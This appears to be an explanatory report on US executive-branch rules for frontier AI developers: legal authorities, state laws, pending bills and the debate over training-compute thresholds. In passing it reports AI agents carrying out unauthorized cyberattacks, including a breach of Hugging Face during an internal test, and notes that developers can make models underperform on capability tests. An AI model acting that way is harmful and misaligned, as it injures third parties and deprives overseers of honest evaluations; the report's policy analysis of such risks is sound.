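# Executive-branch rules for frontier AI developers and the monitoring of training compute

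## What these rules are and how they came about

Executive-branch rules for frontier AI are the orders, regulations, licenses and negotiated agreements that a president and his agencies use, without new legislation, to try to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States the executive has done most of this work because Congress has not passed a law on testing such models. When the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reviewed the field in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the only federal testing legislation it could cite was an unpassed bill and a discussion draft. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what a president can do alone, which varies with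 the instrument he picks.

### Orders, rules, licenses and promises

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and Executive Order 14434 is a clear example. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, a week after he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), found that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on any private party and carries no penalty. Trump posted in October that the White House considers people who keep the old term "THE ENEMY", but the post did not change the order's legal effect.

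The order affects companies somewhat, but only through the agencies. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so Arnold & Porter advise firms to choose their language carefully in proposals and filings. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, but only Congress could enact it. Until then, the new term has the meaning federal law already gives artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives people set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and frontier models both meet that definition, so every rule aimed at frontier models needs a narrower category. The sections below use "AI", as the statutes and earlier orders do.

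Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns tasks to named agencies and sets deadlines. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the personnel office had 60 days to widen a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. Under the order's standard closing provisions, agencies must carry it out within existing law and appropriations, and nobody can use the order as grounds to sue the government. Funding is a constraint here. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

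An agency can impose a legal duty on a company only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and it usually uses that power by issuing a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposed text, takes public comments, responds to the serious ones and publishes a final version. The final rule binds companies, with whatever penalties the underlying statute provides, and companies can challenge it in court. The process takes months at best and often years. It also makes rules harder to repeal, since the agency generally has to go through the same steps again.

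A license order is much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can write to a single company and tell it that a particular product now needs a license. In August 2022 the government sent Nvidia such a letter, requiring a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nobody outside the government sees or comments on a draft. These letters can also cover more than shipments abroad, because the law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

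Companies can also simply make promises, as six did when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) pointed out that the accord's original text contained no firm deadlines and no clear consequences for a company that fell short. When the signatories accepted some dates in December, The News International wrote that they "must" have independent board committees meet by the end of January, but the White House had said only that they "will aim to", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even so, Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice or, for a listed company, as a misstatement to investors.

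### Why regulators look at compute

Whichever instrument an agency uses, it has to decide which models to worry about, ideally before they exist. That is the attraction of compute.

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what output it produces from a given input. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, code and images broken into trillions of small pieces, and the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. After comparing the predictions with the actual pieces, a training algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Developers then train the model further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make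 high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

Training a model comes down to multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed rather than the total. A single chip is far too slow for frontier training, so developers connect many thousands of chips over a fast network into a computing cluster and run it for weeks or months.

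Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40 percent utilization (the share of peak speed actually achieved). Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The main reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was 10²⁶ FLOP, just over three times as much. The developer has to decide the number of chips, their type and the length of the run before training starts, and can estimate utilization from earlier runs. A regulator who asks for those figures can therefore estimate how much compute the run will use before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested.

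The fullest statement of the case for governing AI through compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can stop someone from having. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, and both the chips and the operations they perform can be counted. The supply chain is extremely narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would let governments see who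 is building what, steer resources toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules by restricting access to chips.

Training compute matters to these rules because it strongly affects what a model can do. Over many years, models trained with more compute have been reliably better at predicting text and broadly better at other tasks. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability and risk, in ways that matter for regulation. Algorithms improve, so a given level of capability needs less compute each year, and a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies) gradually comes to correspond to a different level of capability than its drafters intended. A small specialized model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a chatbot a hundred times its size. Training compute also doesn't show what a company does with a model after training.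 Sastry and colleagues concede much of this and warn that badly scoped controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

Training compute seems to be a decent first filter but a poor measure of danger. Governments can use it to identify the few projects that deserve a closer look, early enough for that look to be useful. Judging how dangerous a model is requires testing the model itself. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach by defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This criterion is closer to the harm the government fears, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test.

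### The sequence to December 2026

- January 19, 2021: On the last full day of his first term, Trump signs Executive Order 13984. It directs the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, companies that rent out computing power over the internet, verify the identity of foreign customers.
- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, give the Biden White House voluntary commitments to test their models for security risks before release. Eight more join in September.
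- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among much else, it has Commerce demand reports from developers of the largest models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term.
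- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which has agencies design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities before their release.
- June 2026: By a license order, the administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia sign the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits.
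- December 3, 2026: After a meeting with administration officials, the six companies agree to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

The main American attempt to govern AI through compute lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it in Executive Order 14148, as item (ggg) in a list of his predecessor's actions, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. People often attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. Trump did so himself in a December 2025 order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which credits Executive Order 14179 with ending what he calls an "attempt to paralyze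 this industry".

Executive Order 14179 dealt with what agencies had already done under the old order, since revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel those actions. In it, Trump told three of his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order, and to identify any that stood in the way of his own policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that would take time, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

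The new administration had no binding regulation on developer reporting to undo, because Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it by the time Trump took office. Biden's separate order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until July 2025.

The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the later Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Executive Order 14110. It also saw an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, toward security against cyberattacks and similar threats. The administration did not present the new order as a return to the earlier one. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the president's achievements.

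Executive Order 14409 also includes a reassurance to developers that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing one. This means only that agencies cannot find such a power in that section. The order's general provisions expressly preserve any power they hold under other laws. Anthropic received its license order that same month.

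## Finding the legal power to make rules

Executive Order 14409 leaves agencies with only the powers other laws give them, so an official who wants to require something of an AI developer must first find the authority in those laws. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed him to do it. Congress hasn't passed a statute for overseeing frontier models, so the executive has to work with older laws written for other purposes, five of which are serious candidates.

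| Legal power | What the executive can demand | From whom | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, records, inspections, sworn testimony | Any person, including a purely domestic company | Congress has to keep renewing most of the act; a president can drop a particular rule |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A halt to foreign transactions, or conditions and record-keeping for them | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with foreigners | The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year |
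| Export Control Reform Act | A license before technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Anyone who holds controlled technology | The statute is permanent, but Commerce can withdraw a control in days |
| Government purchasing | Contract terms, which could include testing and disclosure | Companies that want federal business | The next president can revoke the order |
| Consumer-protection law | Special reports; an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies | The statute is permanent, but commissioners can drop a case |

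### Four laws with partial reach

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Trump used the act in January 2021 for his order on foreign customers of cloud providers, and it suits that purpose. It gives a president very little power over an American company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to Americans. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the act, and federal judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer that publishes its model's weights would probably try the same argument. The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*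 that a president can't use it to impose tariffs.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a stronger tool. Congress exempted decisions under it from the usual notice-and-comment process and from most judicial review, so the administration could issue a license order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 without publishing a draft. But the act covers only what leaves the country or reaches a foreign national, so it doesn't cover a release to American citizens. The regulations also exclude published technology, so openly posted weights are largely exempt. An administration can also withdraw export controls quickly. In the last days of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

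The president's power over federal purchasing comes from a 1949 procurement law, which lets him set policies he considers necessary for economical and efficient government. Trump used it in July 2025 to tell agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. He could ask for safety testing in the same way, but a developer could refuse by giving up the government's business. Courts also check that such demands are related to purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees because they thought it was not related closely enough.

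The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which opened an inquiry into frontier developers in 2026, enforces the main consumer-protection law. It can readily act against a developer that promises a safety test and doesn't run it. Acting against one that made no promise is harder, because the commission then has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it used that power to study the investments and partnerships of Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A standing rule on model safety would be harder to make, since the FTC's procedure for writing trade rules takes years and the injury would mostly be hypothetical.

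### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which applies even where there is no foreign buyer, federal contract or misled consumer. Congress passed the act to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president move defense orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue, Title III lets him pay for new production capacity, and Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including section 705. Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from "any person", and inspect their premises, where this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. He can also use it to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

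Mehra (2025) presents the critics' case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She argues that Biden stretched a supply law into safety regulation. She accepts that the wording is broad, but reads the president's discretion as limited to the act's purpose of ensuring the availability of goods and services critical to defense. Past presidents used the act for things like rare earth minerals and ventilators. She points out that AI was not in short supply, as the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year or so after Biden's order. She suspects that the government wanted the reports mainly to prepare future regulation.

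Defenders point out that the Commerce Department has used section 705 for decades to send compulsory surveys to whole industries, on subjects from printed circuit boards to spacecraft parts. Companies had to respond even when nothing was scarce.

The text favors the defenders on this point. Presidents used Titles I and III, which deal with production, for ventilators and minerals. The power to study an industry doesn't require a shortage, since the government uses surveys to find out whether there is one. "National defense" is also a broad term. In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after September 11, the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems.

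Mehra's evidence about Biden's motives is weaker than it looks because the passages she quotes, on ethical development, content labels and discrimination, come from the order's introduction and general principles. Section 4.2, which contains the reporting duty, has the narrower purpose of keeping safe, reliable and effective AI continuously available, including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

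The defenders' argument has a problem too. An industrial survey is usually a one-time inquiry into what an industry can make, but Biden wanted continuing reports that included the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether a model helps a novice build a weapon isn't obviously a fact about industrial capacity. Commerce argued in its 2024 proposal that the military will depend on these models and needs to know that they are reliable and secure. This argument works well for questions about computing clusters or the theft of weights, but seems strained for some of the others. Nothing in section 705 lets the government order a developer to run a particular test or keep a model off the market. I read the text as supporting a reporting rule with a defense purpose and nothing stronger.

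 No court has ruled on the question, because Trump revoked the order before Commerce had finished its rule.

Mehra describes how a president could lawfully use the DPA for AI. The order would need a concrete "nexus" to national defense, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She takes the nexus test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced strikers. The court based that decision on a conflict with labor law, so its remarks about a nexus carry less weight than she gives them. A reporting order written in late 2026 would come closer to passing her test anyway, because the threat is no longer speculative. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have since carried out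 unauthorized cyberattacks.

### Whether section 705 is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the deadline of September 30, 2025, and most of the act lapsed until November, when a new law revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2025 edition of that report lists four sections that never expire, and Section 705 isn't among them.

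Congress acted early the next time. In the first days of September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that also extended "defense production" programs, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported. The funding runs to December 11, 2026, and the DPA extension most likely ends then too. So section 705 outlived its scheduled expiry, after a gap of about six weeks, but in early December it again had only days left.

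A lapse may matter less for section 705 than for the rest of the act. Its opening words entitle the president to information while the act is in effect and for two years afterward. But a company could argue that the general expiry clause overrides those words, so it would be risky for an agency to base a permanent reporting system on them.

### Major questions and free speech

Even when a statute seems to authorize a rule, the rule can fail under the major questions doctrine. Courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting the country's electricity generation away from coal. Mehra thinks Biden's reporting requirement might trigger it too. She has no figure for the cost, but she points to the staff and systems companies would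 need, possible product delays, and the 694 AI bills that legislators in 45 states introduced in 2024.

The reply is that reporting leaves every company free to build and release what it likes, and that Congress did speak clearly about reports. Mehra herself expects courts to defer to a president who demands information about security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, because the president has his own constitutional powers in foreign affairs. The tariff decision makes that less certain, because three justices in the majority applied the major questions doctrine to IEEPA even though tariffs concern foreign commerce. The objection would be much more serious against a licensing system based on an old statute, since the government would then decide which products an entire industry could sell.

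The free-speech objection also depends on what the government demands. Developers could argue that a compulsory report is compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the requirement forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects. Reporting the amount of compute used in a training run is a more factual matter. Courts have also been more tolerant of confidential filings with a regulator, which much ordinary regulation depends on, than of statements that a company has to publish.

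Requiring a license to publish model weights would be harder to defend, because it could be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel found that export licensing for encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court reached a final decision. The government could reasonably argue that weights are more like a machine than a publication, because people don't read them to learn each other's ideas, as programmers do with source code, but it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule.

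### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, reassures developers by disclaiming any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials therefore can't cite the framework to make access a condition of release.

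The disclaimer of licensing power in section 3(c) rules out less than developers might hope. It doesn't cover compulsory reports, which aren't licenses, or export licenses, which rest on a different law. Section 3 probably couldn't have created a licensing power even without the disclaimer, because Trump cites no particular statute for the section, only the Constitution and the laws in general. The president can also remove the disclaimer by signing a new order.

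The administration may already have moved past this in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

State legislatures can write new laws instead of relying on an old federal one, and several have, as Tam summarizes in *United States*. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. In *Toward a Federal Framework*,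 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

The Trump administration has tried to stop this. Congress can preempt state laws, or displace them with federal law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump issued an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. He couldn't cancel the laws himself, for the same reason he can't invent duties for companies. The next day, the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

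In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft Great American AI Act that combined federal oversight with a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because of the preemption. That seems right as long as the state duties are in force and the federal ones are only proposals.

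### What only Congress could add

Congress could pass a statute that lets the government test models without the developer's consent and block the release of dangerous ones in the United States. A statute could also prevent the next president from undoing the arrangement alone. Three bills would do much of this. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

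- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by agreement, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its AI research.
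- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system, with approval required before release. Independent organizations would do the verification.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, also relies on independent organizations but has no binding federal safety standards. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to it.

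*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, regulation would still depend mostly on executive powers until mid-2028.

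The wording of a bill also matters. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after an incident. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

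Anthropic also wants a statute, but with tighter limits on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce would need approval from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model under Anthropic's draft. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend models, and the draft would override some state laws.

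The prospects for these bills changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AP reports that Democrats intend to pursue AI safeguards, but lawmakers still disagree about preemption and Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". He prefers what he calls "self-policing". His March 2026 legislative framework asked Congress to address children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

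*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican formally supporting any of the three bills.

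## Deciding which models and developers are covered

A rule for frontier AI has to define whom it covers, whether an agency writes it now or Congress does later. Ideally, the test would cover the dangerous models and no others, and a company could apply it from its own records before it starts training. These aims conflict because a developer knows its training compute early but learns what the model can do only after testing it.

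Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude from this, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, that cruder tests should trigger lighter duties. On that view, the amount of training compute can justify requiring a company to notify the government and examine its model more closely, but it is a poor reason to keep the model off the market.

Governments have tried six main tests so far.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Can a developer tell in advance? |
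|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (Executive Order 14110, California, New York) | The largest training runs | Capable models built with less compute | Yes, except close to the line |
| 10²³ operations on mainly biological sequences (Executive Order 14110) | Specialized biology models, including academic ones | General models that have also learned biology | Usually, though "primarily" is vague |
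| A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s (Executive Order 14110) | Owners of very large clusters, including cloud companies | Smaller clusters that run for longer; training across several sites | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Models of roughly GPT-4's scale and above | Small models with concentrated abilities | Yes above the line, less surely below it |
| $500 million in yearly revenue (California, New York) | Established companies | Rich startups with few sales | Yes, from last year's accounts |
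| A classified cyber benchmark (Executive Order 14409) | Models that are good at hacking, whatever their size | Biological and other dangers | Only by asking the government |

### The lines in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model by its potential dangers, such as substantially helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. Paul Scharre, who annotated the order for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), explained that other people can easily train such safeguards away. Nobody could say with confidence which models fitted the description, so the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department numerical thresholds to use until it worked out better ones.

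The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks training runs, the first notable model above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The drafters were aiming at future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, and the reporting duty extended to planned training. The California and New York laws use the same number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over something higher or lower. Both look like round numbers close to the training compute of the largest models in 2023.

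For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $70 million in rented chips. At that rate, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model, already exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models. She also describes a loophole in which a developer could keep biological data just under half of the training set so that the general threshold applied instead. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all, because there is less evidence there that scale predicts capability, and data quality matters more.

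The cluster test applied to hardware, whether or not anyone was training a model on it. It covered machines in a single data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that peak takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A developer with half as many chips could do the same in two months without owning a reportable cluster, so both tests were necessary. The words "single datacenter" left another gap, because a developer can split a training run between sites.

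### Europe's lower line and the states' revenue test

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model and manage the risks. In 2024, some frontier models were above this threshold and others below it, whereas the American threshold was higher than any of them had reached. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was above the EU threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including how many businesses use it, so a developer can't be certain that such a model is exempt.

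California uses both compute and revenue to decide which developers are covered. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, and those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier ones. New York adopted the same revenue figure when it amended its act. Revenue has no direct connection with danger, but lawmakers use it to spare small firms. A compute threshold does this less well every year because compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so their $70 million training run would cost roughly half as much in 2026.

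The revenue test misses well-funded companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. It could have trained a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoided California's heavier duties. A test based on spending would cover such a company, but the state would have to define and audit the spending.

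### The classified cyber test

Executive Order 14409 replaces compute with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Under the text the White House published, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini highlighted that choice, since the job could have gone to a civilian body such as the Commerce Department. The test can catch a small model with strong hacking abilities, which every compute threshold would miss. It would also miss a model that could help someone build a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

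A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't receive an assessment has to guess. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to be ready to evaluate their own models against the designation, which is hard because the benchmark is secret. Developers can run public cyber tests, but they don't know how those scores correspond to the NSA's.

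There are decent reasons for the secrecy. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published benchmark might reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the secrecy undermines public trust, because outsiders can't learn how officials judge the most powerful systems or what they conclude. Developers can tolerate the secrecy for now because the framework is voluntary. Under a binding rule it would be a serious legal problem, since American courts generally require fair notice of what the law demands before an agency can punish a violation.

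### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All of these correlations are loose. Capabilities sometimes appear to jump when the error falls only slightly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and cite Hooker on this point.

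They defend it as a first filter because the alternatives are worse for that purpose. Capability tests come too late, and a developer can make a model underperform on them, but it can't cut training compute without weakening the model unless it improves its methods. Other regulators screen in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant's concentration has crossed a set level before it does a full risk assessment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because those had consistently been the leading language models.

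Hooker thinks the relationship is too unstable to base regulation on. Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In two years the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent, and many much larger models scored lower. Falcon 180B, for example, scored far lower than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights.

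This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' number of weights, not their training compute. Compute depends on the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion pieces of text, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so the gap in compute was about fivefold, not twentyfold. The leaderboard's operators also replaced its tests in 2024, partly because some models seemed to have been trained on similar questions. Even with these weaknesses, the evidence supports an important part of Hooker's argument, that better data and methods let a newer model beat an older one that used several times as much compute.

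Both sides cite the same estimate of how much developers can improve a model after pretraining, the long initial training run on text, code and images. According to the estimate, techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker argues that a threshold that ignores an effect this large measures the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler reply that a regulator can set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. They expected these techniques to improve models in general, and doubted that the techniques could let one model overtake others with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. Models released over the next two years tested that prediction.

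Another objection, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. This effect seems minor for a reporting rule, since companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run already want to economize. It would matter more if developers needed a license to exceed the threshold.

### What happened to the thresholds

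Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

A threefold gain is close to the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Heim and Koessler, found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. If the halving time is fourteen months, matching what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years. If it is five months, it would take only about 7 × 10²³. The compute needed is clearly falling, but a regulator who tried to correct for this by formula could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

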